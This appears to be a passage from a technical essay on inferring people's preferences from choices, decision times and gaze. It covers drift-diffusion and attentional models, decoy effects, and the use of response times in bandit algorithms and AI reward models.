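The stakes should matter as well, if people set their thresholds sensibly. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, work out when a person should stop thinking and choose if every moment of thought lowers her utility. The more it lowers her utility, the sooner she should decide and the more mistakes she will make. She should also think longer when she expects options of a given type to vary widely in value. In their example, two houses differ in utility by as much as two lunches do. Since houses generally vary more than lunches, she should spend longer on the houses. Her choices between the houses will then be more consistent, and an observer who assumes a single β will wrongly infer that the houses differ more in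 utility than the lunches do.

Psychologists who fit the Boltzmann formula to learning experiments often call β "reward sensitivity". Bian, Guo and Wang (2025) point out in *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* that, under the drift-diffusion model, β is the distance between the thresholds multiplied by the rate at which value turns into drift. A patient with a low β may care little about rewards, or may just decide on less evidence.

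A changing threshold can even lead an observer to rank options wrongly, if the observer has to infer the ranking from separate comparisons. Suppose someone values soup above a sandwich by 0.6 and curry above the same sandwich by 0.5. On busy days she chooses between soup and the sandwich with a threshold of 1, and picks the soup 77% of the time. At weekends she chooses between curry and the sandwich with a threshold of 2, and picks the curry 88% of the time. An observer who assumes a single β and never sees her choose between soup and curry will correctly infer that she prefers both to the sandwich, but will wrongly conclude that she likes curry better than soup.

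### Head starts and misleading evidence

So far the evidence has started midway between the thresholds. If it starts at *z*, closer to one of them, the person needs less evidence for that option than for the other. In the notation used here, the formula that Bian and colleagues give for this case becomes

P(A) = [1 − exp(−2m(a + z))] / [1 − exp(−4am)]

This is no longer the Boltzmann model, and the difference can reverse her apparent preference. If A is better than B by 0.5 and the threshold is 1, but B is the default and the evidence starts at −0.5, halfway to the threshold for B, she chooses A only 46% of the time. With this starting point, she chooses the default more often than not unless the alternative is better by more than about 0.6.

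Ratcliff and colleagues describe several things that shift the starting point. People start closer to the answer that is right more often. Their previous response can also shift the starting point, so the cyclist may start the morning closer to the road she took yesterday. A bonus for one answer changes both the starting point and the drift. In *The Diffusion Decision Model* (2008), Ratcliff and McKoon used separate experiments to show that task difficulty affects the drift, instructions to be fast or accurate affect the thresholds, and how often each answer is right affects the bias.

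A head start for the default can be reasonable, because a chooser who has learned that defaults are usually well chosen should need less evidence to accept one. Fudenberg and colleagues find that their optimal chooser also needs less evidence for an option she expects beforehand to be better. The head start will still mislead an observer when the default is the worse option.

A bias in the drift has a different effect. Suppose the evidence itself leans towards the default, lowering the drift by 0.7 at every moment. The table gives the share of choices that go to the better option, which is again better by 0.5.

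| | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 73% | 88% |
| Evidence starts 0.5 closer to the default | 46% | 79% |
| Drift shifted by 0.7 towards the default | 40% | 31% |

Accumulating more evidence reduces the effect of a head start but increases the effect of a bias in the drift. If we ask someone to take her time and she then chooses the default less often, a head start probably influenced her earlier choices. If she chooses it more often, either her evidence is biased or she really prefers it, and we can't tell which from her choices.

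The drift can also depart from value because information about some qualities may arrive sooner than information about others. Ratcliff and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged sentences such as "a bird is a robin". People tended to answer "true" early on, because the two words are closely associated, and "false" only later. They also mention a study of food choices in which people seemed to register a food's taste before its healthiness. Someone who cares about both may prefer an apple to a cake overall but still usually take the cake when she is in a hurry, because her evidence reaches the threshold before health has had much influence. An observer who sees only her hurried choices will get her ranking wrong. The drift can also change with where a person looks.

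Sometimes the drift may not reflect value at all. Bian and colleagues model people who switch between an engaged state, in which drift follows value, and a lapsed state, in which they guess. Lapses don't change which option a person chooses more often, but they limit how consistently she can choose it. If she guesses 20% of the time, she can't choose her favourite more than 90% of the time, however much she prefers it. An observer who ignores lapses will therefore underestimate her strongest preferences most.

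### Thresholds that fall over time

A person may also lower her threshold as she deliberates. Whether she should do so depends on what she knew beforehand. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to decide between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible, and his solution corresponds to a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold suits someone who knows how much better one option is than the other, but not which one is better. If her evidence is still balanced after a long time, she can only attribute that to noise, so she has as much reason to continue as when she started.

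People seldom know in advance how much two options differ. Balanced evidence then suggests that the options are about equally good, and there is little point in thinking further. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if the person's initial uncertainty about each option follows a normal distribution, and thinking has a constant cost, her best threshold eventually falls to zero. For long decisions it is approximately

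b(t) ≈ 1 / [2c(1/σ² + t/α²)]

where *c* is the cost of thinking per unit of time, σ² is the variance of the value she expects an option of this type to have, and α is the amount of noise in her evidence about each option. The second term in the brackets grows with time as she learns, so the threshold ends up roughly inversely proportional to the time she has spent.

With a fixed threshold, slow choices are as accurate as fast ones, because the odds of choosing the better option depend only on where the evidence ends up. A falling threshold in effect lowers β for slow choices, making them less accurate. At every moment she is still more likely to pick the better option than the worse one, so her most frequent choice reveals her favourite. But close decisions tend to take longer and so end at a lower threshold. An observer who assumes a single β will therefore underestimate her weak preferences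 relative to her strong ones. As with the tram season ticket, this can lead to bad advice even when the ranking is right.

It is unclear how often people lower their thresholds. Many experiments find that slow choices are less accurate, as the theory predicts. When Fudenberg and colleagues fitted data on food choices, a near-optimal threshold described more participants than a fixed one did. But Ratcliff and colleagues cite a reanalysis of ten studies from three laboratories, with hundreds of participants, in which a fixed threshold fitted the great majority better. Most of the support for falling thresholds came from experiments on monkeys, or on people doing tasks designed for monkeys.

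Part of the disagreement is over how to explain slow errors. In Ratcliff's version of the model, the drift varies from one trial to the next. When the drift is weak, a person is both slower and less accurate, so slow errors appear even with a fixed threshold. Milosavljevic and colleagues found that, in their food data, falling thresholds improved the fit of the simplest model but added nothing once the drift, the starting point and the time taken to see and respond could vary between trials. Fudenberg and colleagues object that this extra variation has no basis in a theory of optimal learning. That is a fair complaint about the explanation, but people needn't be optimal learners, and the fit counts in favour of fixed thresholds, at least for quick choices.

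The optimal-stopping theory also has a weakness. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if the penalty for thinking can change over time in any way, almost any pattern of choices and decision times is optimal for some decision-maker.

### Three or more options

A model with two thresholds cannot represent a choice among three options, and Ratcliff and colleagues see no simple way to extend it. For such choices, researchers usually give each option its own accumulator, a running total of the evidence in its favour. In a race model, the totals grow independently, and the option whose total reaches its threshold first is chosen. In competing-accumulator models, the growth of one total holds back the others.

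In an independent race, as in the Boltzmann model, adding an option can make the existing options less likely to be chosen but never more likely. Real choices break this rule. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with gambles. One gamble offers an 83% chance of $12 and another a 67% chance of $15, so both are worth about $10 on average and the choice is difficult. Adding a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble in both respects, makes people more likely to choose the first. Adding a 62% chance of $13 instead, which is likewise worse than the second gamble, makes them more likely to choose the second. About 20% of choices showed this reversal. In an earlier study of products such as cars, restaurants and beers, 93 people came back after two weeks to face the same choices with an inferior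 option added, and the share of choices going to the option it made look good rose by nine percentage points.

Psychologists call this the attraction effect and the added option a decoy. Placing the added option elsewhere can produce two related effects. In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes the option that is now in the middle more popular. In the similarity effect, a new option that is very similar to an existing one, and about as good, takes choices mainly from that option.

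The Boltzmann model can't produce any of these effects. A new option adds a term to the sum in the denominator, which lowers the probability of every other option by the same proportion. It can't raise the probability of an existing option, as in the attraction and compromise effects, or lower one by a larger proportion than another, as in the similarity effect, which is Debreu's objection about near-duplicates. An observer who only sees choices made alongside the $10 decoy will conclude that the person prefers the $12 gamble, and one who only sees choices made alongside the $13 decoy will conclude the opposite. Combining the two sets of data might cancel the errors, but decoys need not be balanced outside the laboratory, where a shop that wants to sell a particular model will put an inferior one next to it.

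Several accumulation models do produce the effects. The oldest is decision field theory, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Drift Diffusion Model* describes as the starting point for applying such models to preferences. In this theory, attention moves at random between attributes, such as price and quality, and each option's total rises or falls according to how it compares with the others on the current attribute. In the version for several options, the options also inhibit each other, and the inhibition is stronger between similar options. A decoy that keeps losing its comparisons ends up with a negative total, which reverses its inhibition and boosts the similar option that beats it.

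The leaky competing accumulator, another model that Howes and colleagues review, explains the attraction effect by loss aversion. The option far from the decoy has a large disadvantage compared with each of the other two options, while the option close to the decoy has a large disadvantage only compared with the far option. If disadvantages weigh more than advantages, the option close to the decoy wins.

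Which explanation is right matters to an observer inferring someone's values. Inhibition between similar options is part of how someone decides, so it would be natural to leave it out of her values, whereas an aversion to losses might be something she cares about. But the models that Howes and colleagues review account for many of the same reversals, and Ratcliff and colleagues warn that multi-option models are hard to tell apart.

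### Whether the reversals are mistakes

Howes and colleagues argue that people who maximise could still show these reversals, which many researchers have taken as proof that people don't maximise anything. Nobody can work out exactly what a gamble is worth at a glance, but a person has two imperfect sources of information. She can roughly calculate each gamble's value, and she can compare gambles directly to see which has the higher probability or the bigger prize. Suppose her rough calculation makes two gambles look equally good, and she then notices that one of them beats a third gamble on both probability and prize. Good gambles beat others more often than bad ones do, so this is weak evidence in its favour, and she should choose it. In simulations, a chooser who combined both sources earned more than one who relied on calculation alone, and also showed the reversals.

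Chen, Chang and Howes (2021), in *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making*, extended the argument to someone who gathers information step by step. They trained an artificial agent to choose among three gambles. At each step it could calculate the value of one gamble, compare two gambles on one attribute, or stop and choose. Every calculation or comparison carried a small penalty and could be wrong, and the agent earned a reward only for choosing the best gamble. Although nobody programmed it to respond to decoys, it showed the attraction effect in the three types of task where people show it, and not in a fourth where the decoy was placed to favour neither main gamble.

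The argument shows that the reversals could come from a good general policy, but not that each reversal is correct. A decoy gives information about which of the other options is better when the options are a random selection from a wider range, but it gives little when an experimenter or a shop has placed it deliberately. Someone who follows a generally sensible policy will then be misled.

Even so, the account helps an observer, because it holds that the decoy changes the person's estimate of her values but not the values themselves. An observer who models that estimate can fit one set of values to her choices with and without the decoy, whereas the Boltzmann model needs a different set for each situation.

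Some of the evidence fits the idea that people use comparisons to settle close calls. Howes and colleagues report that the attraction effect is weaker when the main options differ more in expected value. The effects also tend to shrink under time pressure, so hurried choices may be noisier than careful ones but less sensitive to decoys. Hao and Lewis (2024) found that differences in how people rank the attributes explain part of the variation in reversals.

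### How well the model fits choices between goods

The drift-diffusion model has long been successful in tasks with a right answer, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. It predicts how often people make errors and the full distribution of their response times, including the long tail of slow responses. The evidence for choices between goods is thinner but encouraging. When Milosavljevic and colleagues estimated the drift separately for each difference in ratings, it rose almost linearly with that difference, with a squared correlation of 0.99 without time pressure and 0.95 with it. This supports the assumption an observer needs most, that drift is proportional to the difference in value.

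That study had only eight participants, though, and the drop in accuracy under time pressure was not statistically significant at the 5% level. One student's choices agreed with the ratings more often under pressure, 81% of the time instead of 67%, which a lower threshold can't explain. The researchers also measured value by ratings on a five-point scale, so some of the "errors" may have been cases where a student knew what she wanted but the scale was too coarse to show it.

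The best-fitting version of the model was also not the one that yields the Boltzmann formula. Its drift varied from trial to trial, which limits how consistent a person can be. If her drift averages 0.5 but varies between trials with a standard deviation of 0.5, she will choose the worse option about 16% of the time even with an unlimited threshold, because on those trials the drift is towards that option. As long as the variation is symmetrical, she still chooses her favourite more often, but β no longer equals twice the threshold.

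Despite its many adjustable parts, the model makes predictions that data can contradict, provided it has ordinary noise within each trial and a normally distributed drift. Ratcliff and colleagues discuss a proof that accumulation models can match any set of choices and times if the drift may vary between trials in any way. They reply that the proof relies on models with practically no noise within a trial, where differences in drift between trials produce all the variation in choices and times.

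*Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* (Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions that must hold before we can infer values from the drifts. The model must fit each pair of options, and the drifts must also add up across pairs. If the drift is 0.3 for A over B and 0.2 for B over C, it must be 0.5 for A over C. The paper's version of the model lets the threshold change during a decision, but it must change in the same way for every pair. The person who chose soup on busy days and curry at weekends would fail this second condition, and a researcher could detect this from her recorded decision times.

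The model's best support also comes from very fast decisions. In the food experiment, each pair of pictures appeared for a fiftieth of a second, and the students answered with an eye movement about half a second later. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*, intended the model mainly for responses that take less than a second, and thought that much slower ones probably involve several attempts at a decision. Decision field theory has had some success with slower choices between gambles and between consumer products. But someone who spends a month choosing a house will probably visit some, rule others out and change her mind about what she wants. There is little reason to expect one drift and one pair of thresholds to describe that whole process.

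## What decision times add

Under the drift-diffusion model, decision times can separate the strength of a person's preference from her caution. They also help an observer infer which of two options she prefers, with much weaker assumptions about how she decides.

### When the more frequent choice is not the preferred one

In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) consider someone who chooses repeatedly between two options, x and y. Let *v* be the value of x minus the value of y, which varies between occasions. She takes x whenever *v* is positive, and she prefers x if the average of *v* is positive. If she takes x 60% of the time, *v* is positive 60% of the time, but its average could still be negative, because *v* may be much further from zero on the other occasions. Without some assumption about the noise, an observer cannot tell from choice frequencies which option she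 prefers. The Boltzmann model avoids this problem by assuming symmetric noise, which is as likely to raise *v* by any given amount as to lower it by that amount.

Symmetry can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose x is a lottery that pays 20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise nothing, and y is a certain payment of 1. A person's utility for a sum of money is that sum raised to a power, which varies from day to day between 0.4 and 1.4, with every value equally likely. When the power is below 1, she dislikes risk and takes the certain payment, which happens on 60% of days. On those days the lottery's utility is at most 0.83 lower than the payment's, but on the other days it can be as much as 2.31 higher. The lottery's utility is 0.05 higher on average, so an observer who assumes symmetric noise would wrongly infer from her choices that she prefers the certain payment.

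The conclusion in this example depends on how we compare her utility on different days. If we instead average the certain sum she would accept in place of the lottery each day, we get about 0.88. This is less than the payment of 1, so by this measure she prefers the payment. When a person's tastes fluctuate, it isn't obvious that her average utility determines what she prefers. The definition is easier to defend when her tastes are stable and only her perception of the options is noisy.

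### Fast choices and large differences

People usually decide faster when the difference between the options is larger. Psychologists have found this pattern, called the chronometric relation, even when people judge which of two numbers is bigger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also cite a 1937 study of favourite colours, and more recent studies of gambles and of choices between sooner and later payments. The researchers in the recent studies estimated people's values from their choices with the two-option Boltzmann formula, so their evidence for the relation already depends on an assumption about the noise.

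If the relation holds, decision times carry information about the size of *v* that choices alone do not. Let *p* be the probability that she chooses x. Let F(x)(t) be the share of her x choices that she makes within time *t*, and F(y)(t) the same for y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that she prefers x, or is indifferent, if

F(y)(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F(x)(t) at every time t

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p makes this easier to interpret. For every time limit, she must have chosen x within that limit at least as often as y. Suppose the cyclist takes the flat road on 60 mornings and the hill road on 40, and decides within five seconds on half of the flat-road mornings. That is 30 mornings, so she can decide that quickly on at most 30 of the 40 hill-road mornings. Her hill-road decisions can therefore be only somewhat faster than her flat-road decisions.

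The proof works by turning times into sizes. Since larger differences lead to faster choices, the choices made within a given time are the ones where the difference exceeded some size *w*. If x is ahead at every time limit, differences larger than *w* favour x at least as often as they favour y, for every *w*. The average of *v* can be written as

average of v = ∫ [P(v > w) − P(v < −w)] dw, for w from 0 to infinity

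and no part of this sum is negative, so the average can't be negative either. The observer doesn't need to know how steeply decision times fall as differences grow, only that they fall, and in the same way for both options.

With a long enough time limit, the criterion requires x to make up at least half of her choices, so it never favours the option she chooses less often. Decision times can break an exact tie, but otherwise they only confirm what the frequencies suggest or give the observer a reason to withhold judgement. In the lottery example, differences above 0.83 occur only in the lottery's favour, so all her fastest choices are for the lottery even though she usually takes the certain payment. Neither option meets the criterion, so the observer draws no conclusion rather than a wrong one. The same caution is useful when someone's choices among three options form a cycle, because at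 most two of the three majorities can meet the criterion, and if two do, the third is misleading.

Choices that follow the drift-diffusion model always meet the criterion in favour of the better option, provided the evidence starts midway between the thresholds. With fixed thresholds, decision times have the same distribution for both options, so the criterion only requires that the better option be chosen more often. If the thresholds fall over time, the better option is still the likelier choice at every moment, so it is chosen more often within any time limit. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the criterion also favours the better option in any random utility model with symmetric noise. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model therefore loses nothing by using their criterion, as long as there are enough data to estimate the distributions of decision times.

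### Distraction, defaults and habit

Some things that affect decision times have nothing to do with value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the conclusion still holds when there are random delays, provided they are independent of *v*. For example, the better road still meets the criterion if the cyclist's phone slows her down equally often whichever road she is about to take, but it may not if she lingers over her phone mainly on mornings when she is dreading the hill.

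The data can also come from many people who each choose once. A preference for x then means that x gives the group more total utility. But some people decide faster than others, and the conclusion holds only if speed is unrelated to what people want. If the people who like x are quick at everything, an observer will mistake their speed for strong preferences.

A head start for one option is a more serious problem. The person whose evidence started halfway to the threshold for the default chose the better option only 46% of the time. She also chose the default faster, because the evidence had less distance to cover. The default is therefore ahead at every time limit, and an observer who applies the criterion will wrongly conclude that she prefers it. A better check is to change which option is the default and see whether the fast, frequent choice changes with it.

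Habit causes the same error. Suppose the cyclist takes the flat road without thinking on most mornings, but always takes the hill when she stops to think. Her flat-road choices are both more frequent and faster, so they easily pass the test. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulses can affect decision times independently of utility. Their model lets the distribution of *v* differ from pair to pair, so it can accommodate a pair of options that is easy to decide between for some reason other than value. But it still requires the noise to average zero, which excludes a habit that always favours the same road.

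### Predicting choices that nobody has observed

With stronger assumptions about the noise, decision times can also show how someone would choose between options she has never compared. Suppose she chooses soup over a sandwich 90% of the time, and curry over the sandwich 70% of the time. Assume that the noise is symmetric and has the same distribution for every pair, without assuming a particular shape.

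We first find the time within which half of all her curry-or-sandwich choices have ended in curry. She takes this long when the difference equals curry's true lead over the sandwich. We then find the share of all her soup-or-sandwich choices that ended in soup within that time. In these choices, soup's lead over the sandwich came out larger than curry's true lead, and their share is the probability that she would choose soup over curry. If 90% of her soup-or-sandwich choices ended in soup, and she made 88% of those soup choices within that time, the prediction is 0.9 × 0.88, or 79%.

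The Boltzmann formula also gives 79%, from the choice frequencies alone. If the decision times had implied a very different figure, the observer would have had reason to doubt the formula's exponential shape, which they couldn't test using only the choices from these two pairs.

### Separating preference from caution

The drift-diffusion model links times and values more tightly. Count each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1. With a value difference of *m* and thresholds at *a* and −*a*, the formulas for choices and times give

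mean choice / mean decision time = m/a

log-odds of A over B = 2am

Their product is 2m², which does not depend on the threshold. An observer can halve it and take the square root to get the size of the value difference, then divide to find the threshold. The table shows this calculation for the three cases from the previous section that an observer could not tell apart from choices alone.

| True difference in value | True threshold | Mean choice / mean time | Log-odds | Product |
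|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The product is the same in the first two rows, which differ only in the person's caution. It is four times as large in the third row, where the value difference is doubled.

This answers one version of the objection that a slow choice may reflect care rather than indifference. When someone raises her threshold because the stakes are high, an observer who looks only at the consistency of her choices will overestimate her preference, and one who relies on the ratio of choice to time will underestimate it. The product of the two measures is correct, but only if the observer can group choices she made with the same degree of caution and has enough of them to estimate both averages.

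The calculation also assumes a fixed amount of noise in her evidence. If her value differences, noise and thresholds all doubled, her choices and decision times would not change. So the observer learns only how large her preferences are relative to her own noise. That is enough to compare her preferences with each other if the noise is constant, but not with someone else's.

### Finding the best option in less time

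*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* was the first to use decision times in a bandit problem, in which an algorithm learns by choosing what to try next. Here the algorithm shows a person pairs of options and has a fixed total time to find the option she values most. It divides the mean choice by the mean time for each pair and fits a linear model of her values to these ratios. This recovers her values divided by her threshold, which is enough to rank the options if her threshold doesn't change.

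Decision times help most when preferences are strong. With a threshold of 1, someone picks the better option 98% of the time if the two options differ in value by 2, and 99.8% of the time if they differ by 3. In twenty choices she will probably never pick the worse option in either case, so her choices hardly distinguish the two. But her mean decision time is about a third shorter when the difference is 3. An online shop has this problem when customers skip nearly everything it recommends. An algorithm that doesn't use decision times could present pairs that are closer in value, but people take longer to choose between those, and it isn't clear in advance which pairs are close.

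The researchers tested the method on simulated people. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to choices and decision times from three experiments, then generated new answers from the fitted models. In one experiment, 42 people chose between food gambles, and in another, 31 people accepted or rejected snacks. In all three cases, the algorithm that used times picked the wrong option less often than the versions that used choices alone. The simulated people follow the drift-diffusion model exactly, so the result shows how much times could help if the model were right. The fitted thresholds for the people choosing between food gambles ranged from about 0.7 to 2.5, so under this model β differed by more than a factor of three across people.

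An estimator that combined the ratio with the log-odds, as in the product above, did well less consistently than the ratio alone, probably because each simulated person had a fixed threshold and so no change in caution to correct for. The log-odds are also infinite when someone picks the same option every time, so the researchers had to substitute an arbitrary finite value.

Recorded times also include the time it takes to see the options and press a button. The method assumes that this part is constant and known, but the algorithm found the best option about as often with uncorrected times. Before fitting the snack data, the researchers removed answers faster than 200 milliseconds and those more than five standard deviations slower than average. This removes the fastest guesses and the longest absences, but not answers delayed by a few seconds of looking at a phone. The researchers acknowledge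 that attention varies among people who do such tasks online, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable answers.

### A test with recorded times

The best evidence that decision times improve predictions of real choices comes from Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*. They used an existing experiment in which 100 people chose between a sum of money now and ten dollars later. For each person, they fitted a drift-diffusion model to the first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so. The model mispredicted 6.27% of these when fitted to both choices and times, and 7.54% when fitted to choices alone. A race model mispredicted 12.15% even when fitted to both.

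Using decision times as well as choices avoided about one prediction error in six, or one error for every two people. This improvement is modest, but choices alone already gave over 92% accuracy, which left little room for more. Including times also changed the conclusions about people's values, with the estimates implying more patience for almost 90% of people.

Their estimator chooses a function *g* to minimise the average of

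(t/2) × g² − z × g

where *t* is the decision time and *z* is the choice, 1 or −1. For any one pair of options, the best value of *g* is the mean choice divided by the mean time. The estimator therefore doesn't need the full distribution of decision times, and it can be used with other models of choice as long as the observer can work out this ratio for them.

It also works with one kind of fast error. If the starting point of the evidence varies randomly between trials, people sometimes start close to the wrong threshold and quickly choose the worse option. Echenique and colleagues prove that the ratio is still m/a as long as the starting points average to the midpoint. Their proof doesn't cover a constant head start. For the person whose evidence always starts halfway to the default, the ratio has the wrong sign, at −0.11 instead of 0.5.

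The fitted drift-diffusion model overestimated how much decision times vary. About 95% of the recorded times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, but the figure would be nearer 80% if the model were exactly right. One likely reason for the smaller variation is that people spend a fairly constant part of each trial reading the amounts and pressing a key.

### Reward models for images and text

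Developers who train AI systems usually can't average over repeated choices, because most pairs of outputs get only one judgement. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) therefore train a second model to predict the mean decision time for each pair. Simply dividing choices by these predicted times would turn any error in the prediction into an error in the reward. If the predicted time is 20% too low, the reward comes out 25% too high.

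Their solution starts from a rough first estimate of the reward, for instance from choices alone, and uses it to correct for the gap between the recorded and predicted times. The remaining error is

(true mean time − predicted time) / predicted time × (true reward − first estimate)

Suppose the true reward difference is 1, the first estimate is 0.6, and the predicted time is again 20% too low. The corrected estimate is 1.1, whereas simple division gives 1.25. The corrected estimate has no error if either the predicted time or the first estimate is exactly right.

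Sawarni and colleagues simulated all the choices and times. In one experiment, random neural networks supplied the true rewards for 2,000 pairs. Using times reduced the mean squared error of the learned rewards from 13.1 to 9.3 with a threshold of 0.5, and from 20.2 to 10.1 with a threshold of 2.5. The value lost by picking the wrong option of a pair fell less, by about 15% and 18%. This fits the idea that times mostly add information about the strength of a preference, since many errors in estimated strength don't change which option is ranked higher. The corrected method also did better than using choices alone on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 generated images, where an existing scoring model was used in place of a person.

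Reading time is a bigger problem for text than for images, because it depends on what people read. Sawarni and colleagues' claim that their correction makes a misjudged reading time almost harmless seems too optimistic. If some reading time remains in every recorded time, the second model learns to predict the inflated times, so on average there is no gap left to correct. The estimate is then the mean choice divided by an inflated mean time. With a threshold of 1 and 0.2 units of leftover reading time, a true difference of 1 is estimated as about 0.79 and a true difference of 3 as about 1.87. A constant leftover shrinks strong preferences most but keeps preferences in order, which may be why it hardly mattered in the bandit simulations. When reading time varies with length, even the order can be wrong, because a strong preference between two long answers may look weaker than a mild one between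 two short answers.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, rely on much less. They group comparisons that should have similar background delays, such as those by the same person or with texts of similar complexity, and use only the order of the times within each group. If someone takes 1.2 seconds over one comparison and 2.3 over another, the method favours rewards with a larger gap in the first. It assumes that the probability of a comparison *q* coming next in the ranking, from fastest to slowest, is

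exp(s(q)) / [sum of exp(s) over the comparisons not yet ranked]

where *s* is the reward of the preferred option minus that of the other. An extra item with a score fixed at zero always comes last, which pushes every preferred option's reward above its rival's. For a group with only one comparison, this is exactly the Bradley-Terry model, so developers can mix in judgements that have no recorded time.

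In simulations where some people were systematically slower than others, ResponseRank needed only 61 to 83% of the data to match the Bradley-Terry model. Shuffling the decision times removed this advantage, so it did come from the times. The test on language models, however, used agreement among annotators rather than decision times to measure the strength of preferences.

Grouping by person removes differences in general speed, but it doesn't explain why the same person was slow on one comparison and fast on another. Someone who looks up the president of South Africa may take a minute to compare two answers and end up with no doubt about which is better. ResponseRank would treat this preference as weaker than one she formed at a glance. Developers could put questions that need checking in a separate group, if they know which questions people check.

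## Choices shaped by selective attention

Decision times show how long a person deliberated, but not what she was attending to. If our cyclist spends most of her time at the fork looking at the flat road, she may give the hill road less weight than she should. She gives the riverside path no weight, because she has never noticed it. And on a frosty morning she may compare the roads she knows without thinking of ice. An observer who assumes she fully weighed every option and consideration will misread her in a different way in each case, and each error needs a different remedy.

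### Options that count for less while unattended

In the attentional drift-diffusion model, the drift depends on where the person is looking. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, proposed that while she looks at option A, the evidence for A over B grows at an average rate of

d × (value of A − θ × value of B)

and while she looks at B, at

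d × (θ × value of A − value of B)

The constant *d* sets how fast value turns into evidence. The weight θ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the option she isn't looking at counts. If θ is 1, gaze makes no difference and the model is the ordinary drift-diffusion model.

To estimate θ, the researchers asked 39 hungry students to rate 70 snacks from −10 to 10. Each student then made 100 choices between pairs of snacks they did not dislike, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The model fitted to half of the pooled choices had a θ of 0.3 and predicted the other half well. When the model was fitted to each student separately, θ averaged 0.52 and varied widely, with 35 of the 39 students below 1. Students picked the higher-rated snack only 78% of the time, and for a given difference in ratings they were more likely to pick the snack they had looked at longer.

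Suppose someone values A at 4 and B at 5, and θ is 0.3. If she looks at A 70% of the time, A counts at full value during that time and at 0.3 of its value for the rest, so its average weight is 0.79. The table shows the weighted values of both options.

| Time spent looking at A | Average weight of A | Average weight of B | A counts as | B counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
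| 60% | 0.72 | 0.58 | 2.88 | 2.90 |
| 70% | 0.79 | 0.51 | 3.16 | 2.55 |

Equal looking keeps the options in the right order. At 70%, the evidence drifts towards A on average, although she likes B better.

An observer can still rank A and B correctly if the chooser's eyes wander between them at random. Every sequence of looks is then as likely as the same sequence with A and B swapped, and B gains more than A from the same share of her gaze, so she still chooses B more often. The ranking fails when something unrelated to value keeps drawing her gaze to the worse option. The students looked at the left-hand snack first 74% of the time, and those who did so most tended to choose it more often. This averaged out in the experiment because the researchers put the snacks on random sides. In a shop, a product may stay in a favoured spot for months, and an observer who studies the sales will mistake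 the effect of its position for its appeal.

The model discounts an unattended option in proportion to its value, so attention biases choices more between options that a person likes a lot. If A and B were worth 9 and 10, looking at A for 70% of the time would make A count as 7.11 and B as 5.10. If they were worth 1 and 2, the same split of attention would leave B ahead, at 1.02 to 0.79. The Boltzmann model gives both pairs the same choice probabilities, because the difference in value is 1 in each.

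An observer with an eye tracker can use the model to infer the values behind the choices from the recorded looks. The averages in the table explain the effect but are a bad basis for inferring values, though many researchers have used them to save computing time. The share of time spent looking at each option depends on when the person stopped, and so on the evidence itself, but averaging treats it as fixed in advance. Liu, Fengler and colleagues (2025) proved in *Time-Averaged Drift Approximations are Inconsistent for Inference in Drift Diffusion Models* that estimates made this way can settle on a wrong value however much data there is. In their simplest case, evidence drifts towards a single threshold for half a unit of time and after that only fluctuates. The true drift was 1, but averaging gave an estimate of 2.6 from 10,000 simulated decisions.

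In simulations of the attentional model, averaging made θ too low and so exaggerated the effect of attention. The size of the error depended on the threshold and how much the ratings varied, among other things, which can make comparisons between people unreliable. In one test, the first of two simulated groups had a θ of 0.30 and the second 0.35. In 69 of 200 runs, averaging led to the wrong conclusion that the first group's θ was higher, while the exact calculation never did. Averaging is now harder to justify, because *Efficient Inference in First Passage Time Models* (Liu, Fengler and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast method that works through a decision one look at a time. After each look, it carries forward the probability of every level of evidence that has not yet reached a threshold.

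### Whether gaze causes choice

Correcting for gaze makes sense only if gaze affects the choice. Suppose someone weighs A and B fully, decides on A, and then keeps looking at it until she has spent 70% of her looking time on A. An observer who applies a θ of 0.3 will conclude that A would have had the advantage even if it were worth only 65% as much as B. The observer will then treat her choice as almost no evidence that she prefers A, although it was good evidence.

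Krajbich and colleagues had some grounds for thinking that gaze influenced choice, rather than preference guiding gaze. The students looked first at the snack they liked more only about half the time, and apart from the first and last looks, how long they looked at a snack did not depend on how much they liked it. The researchers also simulated people who look longer at whichever snack they currently favor but whose choices don't depend on gaze. These simulated people reproduced the link between looking and choosing only if they looked back and forth more often than the students did. But the researchers warned that their data alone could not establish that gaze causes choice.

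Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, reanalysed the original experiment and several later ones and found that two of the model's predictions fail. If the model were right, the tendency to choose the snack looked at last would be strongest when both snacks are attractive, but in four datasets it was no stronger, and in some it was weaker. And if looking at a snack makes people more likely to choose it, people who chose the snack they rated lower should have looked at it unusually long, but they did not.

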